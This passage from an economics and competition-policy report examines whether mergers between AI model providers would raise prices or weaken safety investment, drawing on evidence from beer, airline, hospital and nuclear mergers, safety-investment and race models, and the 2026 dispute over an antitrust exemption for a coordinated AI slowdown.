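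*Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2013) found a smaller price effect from the same merger. It compared regions where the merger greatly increased concentration with regions where it did not, and allowed for differences in shipping savings. Higher concentration raised prices by about 2% on average, and the shipping savings offset nearly all of that. The two results differ partly because a comparison between regions misses any increase that happens everywhere at once, and Miller and Weinberg found that much of the increase did.

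This would be a serious problem in studying a merger of AI model providers, since a provider usually posts the same API prices for customers everywhere. The beer case also shows that a merger can pass a UPP test and still raise prices. An authority reviewing an AI deal would need to ask separately whether the remaining large providers would follow one another's prices.

### When simulations predict too much

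After American Airlines and US Airways merged in 2013, fares on city pairs where the merger cut the number of airlines from three to two rose by 2.92% relative to routes it did not affect (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*). A standard simulation predicted an average rise of 6.66%, but a median rise of only 1.45%.

A few routes caused most of the error. The third airline on these routes was tiny, so the simulation treated the merged company as almost a monopolist and predicted fare increases of up to 40%. Actual fares rose much less. The merged airline may have feared that others would start flying these routes, or fares there may never have followed the simple pricing model.

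Chiang and colleagues also trained a neural network on earlier fares to predict prices from market shares, ownership and distance, without assuming that each airline maximises its own profit independently. Its average prediction was 2.16%, and its squared error across routes was more than 80% lower than the standard simulation's. They present the exercise as an illustration. It would be hard to repeat for AI because the network could learn from many routes with different combinations of airlines, while AI model providers compete in a handful of overlapping markets and there have been few mergers to learn from.

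Completed mergers probably did less harm than the ones authorities blocked would have done. Björnerstedt and Verboven cite Ashenfelter and Hosken's study of five mergers between consumer brands, which found price rises of 3% to 7%. Ashenfelter and Hosken argued that blocked mergers might have raised prices by more.

### Hospitals after takeovers

Hospitals provide the most evidence on quality because governments record how many patients die or are readmitted. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) followed 246 American hospitals that other hospitals or hospital groups bought between 2009 and 2013. It compared changes at these hospitals with changes at 1,986 others in the same states that kept their owners. The comparison group excluded hospitals within five miles of an acquired one, since the merger might have affected them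 too.

By the third year after a takeover, patients' ratings of their care had fallen by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to move a hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. The death rate within 30 days of admission hardly changed, with an estimated fall of 0.03 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.14). Readmissions did not change significantly either. Acquired hospitals became better at following recommended treatment steps, but nearly all of that improvement came before the takeover.

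The lower ratings only partly fit the theory. Patients notice how a hospital treats them, and a hospital with fewer competitors has less need to please them. But purchases by owners in the same state should then have done more damage, because a buyer from another state removes little local competition, and they had about the same effect as takeovers in general. Most of the decline came from takeovers by hospitals that had poor ratings themselves, so bad management may have spread to the acquired hospitals.

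A study of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also found that hospital mergers did only limited damage. *Hospital Mergers, Hospital Choice, and Care Quality for Pregnant Enrollees in Medicaid* reports that after mergers, patients had longer journeys to hospital and injuries became more common in one type of delivery, but the other measures of obstetric quality did not change significantly.

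Care improved after some hospital mergers. Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals*, compared 172 merged rural hospitals in the United States with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals.

*Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Eren Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) found a larger effect in Germany. Across 125 acquired hospitals and 821 comparison hospitals, takeovers reduced heart-attack mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were, by 1.24 percentage points over three years. The average death rate was about 13%, so deaths fell by roughly a tenth. Acquired hospitals also became more likely to run a catheterisation laboratory, where doctors open blocked arteries, though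 they may already have been catching up before the takeovers, as the difference in earlier trends was close to statistical significance. Stroke deaths did not change significantly.

German hospitals receive a fixed payment for each type of case, and for some hospitals the payment is less than the cost of treating another patient. These hospitals can't raise their prices to pay for new equipment. Eren Bayindir and colleagues think takeovers gave them access to capital. The improvement appeared even in areas with very little competition, which fits that explanation.

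### When competition between hospitals saved lives

England changed the rules for its hospitals twice, which helps to show when competition improves quality. In the 1990s, National Health Service (NHS) hospitals competed for contracts mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used differences in competition between areas and over time, and found that where hospitals faced more competition, more heart-attack patients died but waiting times became shorter. Buyers could see waiting times but not the quality of heart-attack care, and hospitals seem to have sacrificed that quality to shorten waits.

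From 2006 the NHS let patients choose where to have planned operations. It paid hospitals a fixed price per case and published information on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared trends in heart-attack deaths before and after the reform. In areas where competition was one standard deviation stronger, mortality fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster, from an average of about 14%.

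Heart-attack patients did not choose their hospitals, but Cooper and colleagues argue that hospitals improved their general management to attract patients for planned operations, which also benefited emergency patients. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) also found better survival after the reform. They put the difference between hospitals facing the most and the least competition at 2.3 percentage points and detected no extra spending, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

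The same reform had the opposite effect on hip and knee replacements. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals with more rivals reduced quality and made patients wait longer for these operations. They think this was probably because the fixed price left hospitals with larger losses on hips and knees. A hospital that loses money on each operation has no financial reason to attract more patients.

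In the example of Firms A and B, the merger's effect depends on the margin. If a regulator fixed the price at $10, the merged company could not raise its margin, so the return on safety would fall by the full 30% instead of 15%. But if the price were fixed below cost, a merger could protect quality. At $3, every extra lot would lose a dollar, so Firm A would gain by letting its service get worse and driving customers to Firm B. A merged company would gain less from this, because 30% of those customers would switch to its other model.

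### Safety where accidents are on record

Electricity buyers can't choose the safer nuclear reactor because they don't know which power station supplies them. As the United States deregulated its electricity markets from the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

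Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the safety records of nuclear reactors before and after they were sold with those of reactors that were not sold. She found that the sold reactors became safer and produced more electricity. In a plainer summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she wrote more cautiously that safety had not got worse and may have improved. Lei and Tsai later challenged the analysis, and Hausman (2019) replied. The evidence that reactors did not become more dangerous is stronger than the evidence that they became safer.

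Hausman's explanation is that managers in a competitive wholesale market have their own interest in avoiding incidents, because a reactor that has to shut down sells no electricity. This incentive doesn't depend on customers noticing anything, so a merger would not necessarily weaken it. However, the sales changed both the owners and the pricing rules, so it is hard to say which mattered. There was also no major American reactor accident in this period, so the data can't show how the new owners would have managed the risk of a rare disaster.

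Research on airlines since 1990 has linked financial trouble at a carrier to a higher accident rate. Merging firms could use this to argue that higher profits would pay for more safety, but a company that escapes bankruptcy differs from a healthy one whose profits rise because it has lost a competitor. The healthy company could already afford the safety work, and the merger may have removed a reason to do it.

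### How far this applies to AI models

There appears to be no study of what happened to prices or safety after two leading AI model providers merged, so any lessons about such mergers must be inferred from other industries.

AI prices are not regulated and a merged provider can raise its margin, so a merger would probably harm safety less than the results from England after 2006 suggest. Those results could still apply until the merged provider releases its next model, since the prices of closed models rarely change.

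The hip and knee results could apply to free users and to subscribers who use far more than their fee covers. A provider loses money on these users, so it has little immediate reason to attract more of them with better data protection. It may still improve protection if it expects them to pay later, or if it gives every customer the same protection.

The more worrying condition is whether buyers can see quality. NHS patients could look up death and infection rates. AI customers have benchmark scores and the providers' own safety results, but no common official record of how often each provider's agents leak data or delete files. In this respect, they are closer to hospital buyers in the 1990s. Providers under competitive pressure might focus on speed and benchmark scores, as hospitals did on waiting times, and neglect defences that nobody checks. If so, a merger that reduced this pressure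 could harm hidden safety less than the theory predicts, and might even improve it.

Some buyers have expert help. In England, family doctors saw the results of many patients' treatment at each hospital and could advise later patients. Makers of coding tools are in a similar position, since they often choose models for their users and see which ones fail. Large companies also test models themselves. Competition therefore probably protects safety better in these parts of the AI market than among individual subscribers, so a merger could do more harm to safety there.

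Providers bear only part of the losses from accidents. When an attacker hijacks a coding agent, the customer loses the files. The provider may lose the customer, and perhaps a lawsuit, but can keep selling the model to others. By contrast, a reactor owner loses all of a plant's income when it shuts down. The incentive that seems to have kept reactors safe is therefore weaker for AI providers, except for failures that would force them to withdraw a model.

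The evidence from German and rural American hospitals suggests that an AI developer that can't afford enough processors or security engineers might protect its customers better under a richer owner. An authority could test this by asking what safety work the developer has postponed for lack of money, and whether an investor that doesn't sell a competing model would pay for it.

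## Safety that customers pay for and safety that protects others

Business customers pay for protection against accidents that would cost them money, and a merger can weaken this commercial reward for safety. But few of them choose a model because it refuses to help strangers build weapons, and a provider that delays a risky release loses sales to its competitors. A merger can encourage safety that protects others, because the merged company loses fewer sales by being careful. Leading AI developers made a related argument in 2026 when they asked for permission to slow down together, and American officials mostly responded with suspicion.

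### What buyers notice

Competition rewards a safety improvement only if buyers can see it, care about it and are able to change providers. In the earlier example, Firm A's $1 million defence against prompt injection brought in $1.2 million, assuming that every buyer who would value the defence heard about it. If only half of them did, it would bring in $600,000, and Firm A would not start the project with or without a merger. The project covers its cost only if at least 83% of those buyers hear about the defence, or 98% after a merger and the resulting price rise.

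There is little direct evidence on what buyers notice, but they seem to react to threats to their own data. In February 2025 Australia barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices because of security concerns. Offensive output seems to matter less. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and the next month Grok Code Fast 1 became popular on OpenRouter. Free access in some coding tools probably helped, but the incident apparently didn't deter many programmers.

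Some subscribers regard extra caution as a loss. In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Four plaintiffs are too few to show what subscribers in general think, but their complaint fits the theory. A subscriber gets the whole benefit of a better model and only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing an epidemic.

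### Who pays for an accident

Businesses that build a model into their own products have a stronger reason to care about safety. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies such a market, with one AI model provider and several business customers that compete with one another. The events happen in this order:

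1. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. Each customer negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each customer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The customers compete by choosing how much to produce.

Each company anticipates the later steps. A customer's cost per unit of output, before the provider's fee, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the number of training examples the provider collects and k is the number the customer adds. The fraction is the avoidable cost of accidents, which falls as the data grow. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general-purpose examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduce accidents, and b how costly the avoidable accidents are. The term a covers everything that more data can't improve.

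In the basic version, the provider doesn't pay for accidents. It invests in safety because customers will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Customers invest in safety because it lowers their costs and helps them take business from one another.

Suppose there are ten customers, and each wants as much protection as 200 examples of its own would give. An example costs the provider $1 and a customer $20. If ρ is one half, the provider's data are worth the square root of their number, so 2,500 general examples protect a customer as much as 50 of its own specialised ones. Each customer then adds 150 of its own. One more example from the provider would save each customer 20 cents, or $2 across all ten. If fees are a fixed subscription and the provider has half of the bargaining power, it can collect only $1 of that saving. That just covers the cost of the example, so the provider stops at 2,500.

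The ten customers and the provider would be better off as a group if the provider continued to 10,000 examples, where the last example saves the customers a total of $1, exactly what it costs. But each customer negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has paid for the data, so nobody compensates the provider for the rest of the benefit. This is why Tsoy finds that the provider can underinvest.

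A fee per token makes the problem worse. It raises the customer's cost per unit and puts the customer at a disadvantage against competitors, so each dollar of fees reduces the customer's profit by more than a dollar. With moderately similar products (Tsoy's substitution parameter at 0.5), the provider in the example would collect only about 1,650 examples. This lower figure is more relevant because API providers normally charge by the token.

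Competition between the customers, in this case travel agencies, has the opposite effect. Each agency wants to be safer than its competitors, and under the same assumptions, with β also at one half, they aim for about 2.5 times as much protection as would maximise their combined profit. This competition rewards safety, much as it did for Firms A and B, but because it is between the agencies, a merger between AI providers would leave it in place.

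### What more bargaining power would do

If a merger raised the provider's share of the bargaining power from 50% to 70%, the provider would keep more of each dollar its data saved. Under the subscription, it would then collect 4,900 examples instead of 2,500. This result is the most direct theoretical challenge to the claim that consolidation lowers safety, because it implies that a provider invests more in safety when its customers are too weak to keep most of the benefit.

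However, because the provider's 4,900 examples are as effective as 70 specialised ones, each customer cuts its own contribution from 150 to 130, and the total protection stays at 200. The merger has saved some money and shifted some safety work from the customers to the provider, but the travel agencies' chatbots have just as many accidents as before.

An increase in the provider's bargaining power raises total protection only if the provider already does so much that its customers add nothing. This could well be the case when the customers are small app developers, who rarely have the staff to collect safety data. If ρ and β are both one half, a provider whose share of the bargaining power rises from 50% to 70% then collects 31% more safety data. Because returns diminish, the avoidable cost of accidents falls by only about 6.5%.

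A merger also might not increase bargaining power in Tsoy's sense. In an appendix, Tsoy discusses a market with several providers. Sales teams first match providers with customers, at random in the simplest version. A customer that doesn't like its provider's terms can threaten to move to another provider, which would accept any fee that covers its cost of running the model. Switching has to be somewhat difficult, because otherwise providers would undercut one another until none earned anything on its customers.

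A bank's threat to switch providers lowers the fee it pays but doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety. Suppose better data make Firm A's model worth $1 more to the bank. The bank's alternative is unchanged, so the two have an extra dollar to divide. Firm A gets the same share of that dollar whether the alternative is good or bad, so it has the same incentive to invest in better data. A merger that removes the alternative would therefore raise the fee and leave safety unchanged, as in the earlier example of a bank negotiating with Firms A, B and C.

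Tsoy concludes that the results should not depend much on the number of providers. This is because customers are matched with providers at random, so a safer model doesn't win its provider any customers. The safety diversion ratio therefore has no role, and a merger can't weaken competition for safety-conscious buyers. The appendix doesn't contradict the 15% fall in the return on safety calculated for Firms A and B, because it describes customers who have already chosen a provider and are negotiating the fee.

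The merging firms have a better argument in scale. If two providers had five of the ten customers each, Tsoy's formula would give 625 examples per provider. A merged company that moved all ten customers onto one model would collect 2,500, because each example would help twice as many customers. As before, customers who add their own data would add less to these totals.

Two related models cover other parts of the supply chain. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study one provider and one specialist firm that adapts the provider's AI model. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the provider can leave more of the safety work to the specialist, which now has to meet the standard. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to how Laufer and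 colleagues model the cost of safety and to their omission of competition between customers.

*Safety versus Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) examines how new providers enter the market. A well-known provider has more to lose from a safety scandal, so it gives up some performance to make its model safer. A newcomer under less scrutiny gives up less, and can match the well-known provider's performance with less data. This should reassure a competition authority that worries about entry after a merger, but it is less reassuring about safety because the newcomer competes partly by being less careful.

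None of these models settles how mergers affect external safety. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become rarer as training data grow.

### Harm that no diversion ratio can register

Suppose Firm A could spend four more weeks testing whether a new model helps people make biological weapons. During the delay, it would sell 500 billion fewer tokens, 150 billion of which customers would buy from Firm B instead. At a margin of $6 per million tokens, Firm A would lose $3 million. The tests would save it an expected $2.8 million in lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Because this is less than the lost margin, an independent Firm A would release the model without the extra tests.

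After a merger, the 150,000 lots stay in the company. The delay costs it $2.1 million at the old prices, or about $2.55 million once the price has risen to $11.29. Testing is now worth the delay at either price. The diversion ratio of 0.3, which made the prompt-injection project less profitable, has the opposite effect here because this safety measure loses customers and the merged company gets some of them back.

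This calculation leaves out the expected harm to other people. The diversion ratio is 0.3 and the upward pricing pressure is $1.80 whether the tests would prevent no harm to strangers or an expected $50 million of it. At $50 million, the benefit to society would far exceed the cost of the delay, both before and after the merger. Diversion ratios measure only where customers take their purchases, so they don't count people who might catch a disease because of a model they never used.

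A more careful survey or better sales data wouldn't help with this. The safety diversion ratio wouldn't help either, because it compares the sales a safety measure gains with the sales it takes from a rival. If the measure gains no sales, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

An authority could try to estimate the external benefit separately and weigh it against the higher prices, but it is doubtful whether American competition law allows this. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of competition experts' views on safety agreements between developers, one expert argued that agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to offset a loss of competition with other kinds of benefit, and that a 1978 Supreme Court decision arguably forbids it. In that case, a professional engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the ground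 that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected this defence. Although the case concerned an agreement rather than a merger, two AI providers that defended a merger on grounds of public safety would face a similar objection.

### Why rivals might race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a larger-scale version of the argument in the delayed-release example. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

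A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own and has no reason to take risks. If e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the two leading teams matters. Call the gap Δ and the leader's safety level s. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its best result from doing so is worth just under s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team therefore stays back as long as

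s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this, up to a maximum of 1. A comfortable leader is careful, and a leader with a rival close behind is not.

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know all capabilities | Teams know no capabilities, even their own |
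|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 32% | 0% |
| 4 | 39% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% |

Going from four teams to three cuts the risk from 39% to 32% if the teams know where they stand. The second column shows that, surprisingly, this information makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to cut its safety level to the exact point where it would win. Published benchmark scores help customers compare models, but in this theory they also let developers see how close the race is.

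A real merger combines particular teams rather than removing one at random, so its effect on safety depends on which teams merge. Suppose the three leading teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0. With enmity still at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If the leader buys the runner-up, the gap to its next rival doubles and the risk falls to zero. But if the second and third teams merge, pool their processors and reach a capability of 1.5, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk doubles to 80%. The race model therefore supports mergers that extend the leader's advantage, which are also the most likely to alarm a competition authority. It gives no general reason to welcome mergers between weaker providers trying to catch up, which are probably easier to get approved.

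The race model's assumptions also differ greatly from the market in which Firms A and B sell tokens. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas the leading AI model has changed every few months. The teams have no customers, no regulator and no chance to learn from a small accident before a large one. A losing team can't cause a disaster, although in practice a careless provider in fourth place could release a dangerous model while the leader was still testing. The numbers in the table therefore only illustrate the mechanism. The race model becomes more relevant if developers believe that the first company to automate AI research will pull permanently ahead.

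Developers act as though their rivals' behaviour matters. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. In the race model, this is a promise to set enmity to zero, though OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

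However, some developers' safety frameworks have included clauses that allow competition to weaken safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. The rationale is that withholding a dangerous ability does less good if it is already available elsewhere. But if several companies keep such clauses, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

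### The request to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He said the US government needed to mediate, or at least enable, talks between the companies, and asked for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for certain safety conversations.

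OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, said publicly the same day, 12 September, that they agreed. Altman also said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement describing intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

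The lawsuit followed within a week of Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and they claim that the four companies reached an illegal agreement largely through the public exchange on 12 September. Huamani reports that they object to rivals agreeing with one another to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. A court would have to decide, among other things, whether three executives publicly endorsing a rival's essay amounts to an agreement.

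The case for the developers is that caution costs each of them much less when their competitors are cautious too. Based on Lisk's usage data, other providers of closed models, including Firm B, would pick up about 83% of the sales Firm A loses. If the same pattern applied to a delay, Firm A would lose $3 million by waiting alone, but only about $500,000 if every provider of closed models waited too. A developer might want to run four more weeks of tests but be unable to justify the cost to its shareholders unless the others did the same.

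Felstead argues that even a small risk of prosecution can deter companies from cooperation that would benefit everyone. His examples include testing one another's models, reporting incidents, sharing processors for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause is the hardest to defend under competition law because it restricts output, as a cartel does. Sharing incident reports is much easier to defend, though Felstead warns that exchanging commercially sensitive information can cause legal trouble.

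US officials saw a different motive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), but the administration has taken a similar position. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption, quite different from the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

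People in both parties are suspicious of the companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the exemption request as a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

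That last point fits the race model. A slowdown that holds every company at its current position preserves the leader's advantage, which would make the leader safer in the model and also richer in a market. The proposal can be both sincere and self-serving, so we can't tell from evidence about motives whether it would reduce risk.

The European Union's competition chief has taken the view that competition itself reduces AI risk. There is a reasonable case for this even when safety measures protect people other than the customer. If several teams design safeguards separately, the same weakness is less likely to appear in every model. Similarly, developers that agreed on one testing method could all miss the same danger. Competition also lets employees who think their company is reckless move to a more careful one, and outsiders can judge a provider's safety work better when they can compare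 it with another provider's.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection rejected a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer who examined the existing options, found more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

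The race argument is a weak reason to approve a merger. If Firms A and B merge, a four-week delay still costs them $2.1 million at the old prices, because 70% of the lost sales go elsewhere. A testing agreement among all the leading providers reduces that cost much further and keeps them competing on price. Without supervision, the providers might extend the agreement to prices or usage limits, but an authority can end an agreement that goes wrong much more easily than it can undo a merger.

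### What liability would change

If courts held Firm A liable for the harm its models do to other people, tests that prevented an expected $50 million of damage would be worth $50 million to it. It would run them both before and after a merger, and the diversion ratio would hardly affect that decision.

Who is legally responsible matters less for accidents that hurt business customers. Tsoy considers a regulator that moves part of the existing liability from the travel agencies to the provider. The provider raises its fee to cover the expected payments, and total safety and everyone's profit stay the same. This assumes that the provider and the agencies also bargain over how much safety work each agency must do.

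In Tsoy's model, adding new liability, rather than transferring existing liability, has two effects. It makes each avoidable accident more expensive, which encourages safety work. It also makes the business less profitable, so companies produce less and have less reason to invest in anything. The first effect is larger when more data can prevent most accidents. If most harm is unavoidable, extra liability can reduce safety investment.

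Unlike business customers, strangers have no contract with the provider and can't negotiate a lower price in return for bearing a risk. Liability therefore matters most for external safety, but its effect there is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the provider is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

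A merger could raise this limit. A company worth $1 trillion would have twice as much to lose and might spend up to $100 million to remove the same risk. That is still only a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect without a merger. It may also be impossible to prove which model helped an attacker, especially if several providers sell models with similar abilities.

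### What a minimum standard would change

A minimum standard requires every provider to do a certain amount of safety work whether or not customers would pay for it. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By the end of November he had set out five principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. The outside evaluators could also help with the safety that customers pay for if they published results that buyers could compare.

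The effect of a safety standard depends on where in the supply chain it applies. In the example of the ten travel agencies, a rule that forced the provider to collect 4,900 safety examples instead of 2,500 would leave total protection at 200, because each agency would cut back its own work. The provider would have to collect more than 40,000 before the total rose. A rule that required each finished chatbot to have protection worth 250 examples would raise the total immediately. Tsoy finds that neither kind of standard lowers total safety, but a very strict one could lead customers to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

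That comparison holds for accidents whose costs fall on the agencies. No travel agency will add its own defences against biological weapons, so a standard for external safety has to apply to the provider. The European Union's AI Act already does this to some extent by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Felstead describes this as raising the floor for everyone.

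If the standard requires the four weeks of testing, Firm A no longer loses customers to Firm B by waiting, because Firm B has to wait too. The firms then don't need to merge to solve that problem. A merger can still affect safety work beyond what the standard requires, and the earlier argument about lost rivalry applies to any of that work that is customer-facing.

This approach raises barriers to entry, which is Ferguson's concern. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a provider that sells 500 trillion tokens a year spends 20 cents per million tokens on it. A newcomer that sells a twentieth as much spends $4, which is two thirds of the $6 margin in the running example. A rule like this could leave a merged provider with fewer challengers and make the merger's effect on prices worse.

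Because a small company can still build a dangerous model, it would be safer for lawmakers to set the threshold by what a model can do and pay part of newcomers' testing costs than to exempt smaller developers. Amodei has said that the effect of regulation "really depends" on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune (2026)). An authority reviewing a merger could check that claim for a specific rule by comparing how much compliance would cost per token for the merging firms and for the rival most likely to take their customers.

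## Where switching costs change the analysis

A customer who would prefer another provider may stay because switching is too expensive or too much work. Providers compete hard for customers who are still choosing and can charge locked-in customers more, so a merger may harm the two groups differently. Switching costs also make diversion ratios harder to estimate, and they delay the loss of business that follows a safety failure. Many businesses now use several models, but most seem to rely mainly on one.

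### What ties a customer to a provider

An app developer can redirect requests to another provider by changing a few lines of code. Checking that the app still works takes much longer, and large companies have other ties as well:

| Tie | Why moving is costly | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Instructions that work on one model may fail on another | AI agents that rewrite prompts and rerun tests |
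| Fine-tuned versions | The provider of a closed model normally keeps the adapted parameters | Retraining on the customer's own examples |
| Agent tools | The customer must retest every connection to its databases and software | Common standards for connecting tools |
| Stored memory | A new chatbot knows nothing about the user | Exporting and importing a summary |
| Security approval | A bank may take months to vet a new supplier | Buying through a cloud platform it has already approved |
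| Committed spending | The customer pays the minimum even if it leaves | Commitments that cover several providers' models |

Aggregators such as OpenRouter lower switching costs, as Demirer and colleagues point out. Many providers also accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced. AI-assisted migration could further reduce the technical work of switching, but it does little to reduce the work of a security review and doesn't release a customer from a spending commitment. There seem to be no published measurements of how much AI-assisted migration saves.

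### How often customers move

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, though a substantial minority used a second one for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most firms were experimenting. Their figures are for models rather than providers, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. The figures therefore include firms that used two OpenAI models, and can miss firms that used one model on Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic.

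A customer that uses one model heavily may simply like it best, so heavy use doesn't prove that the customer is locked in. Even a firm that sends a second provider only 5% of its requests has already connected its software to that provider and approved it as a supplier. If the two providers merge, the firm loses the alternative it could have switched to most easily.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, tracked how long new users on OpenRouter kept using a model. Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their systems around it. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, which suggests that they could easily try a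 competitor.

These figures understate loyalty to a provider, because someone who moves to the next Claude model counts as having left the old one. They also can't show whether customers stay because they are locked in or because they are satisfied.

Surveys of large companies suggest that adding a provider is more common than dropping one. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 44% of the companies surveyed used Anthropic's models in production, while OpenAI received about 56% of spending. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI's share to fall only to 53% in 2026. The article also notes that a16z, a venture capital firm, is an investor in OpenAI. a16z cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55%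 used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both. None of these figures measures how many customers left a provider.

### Discounts first, higher prices later

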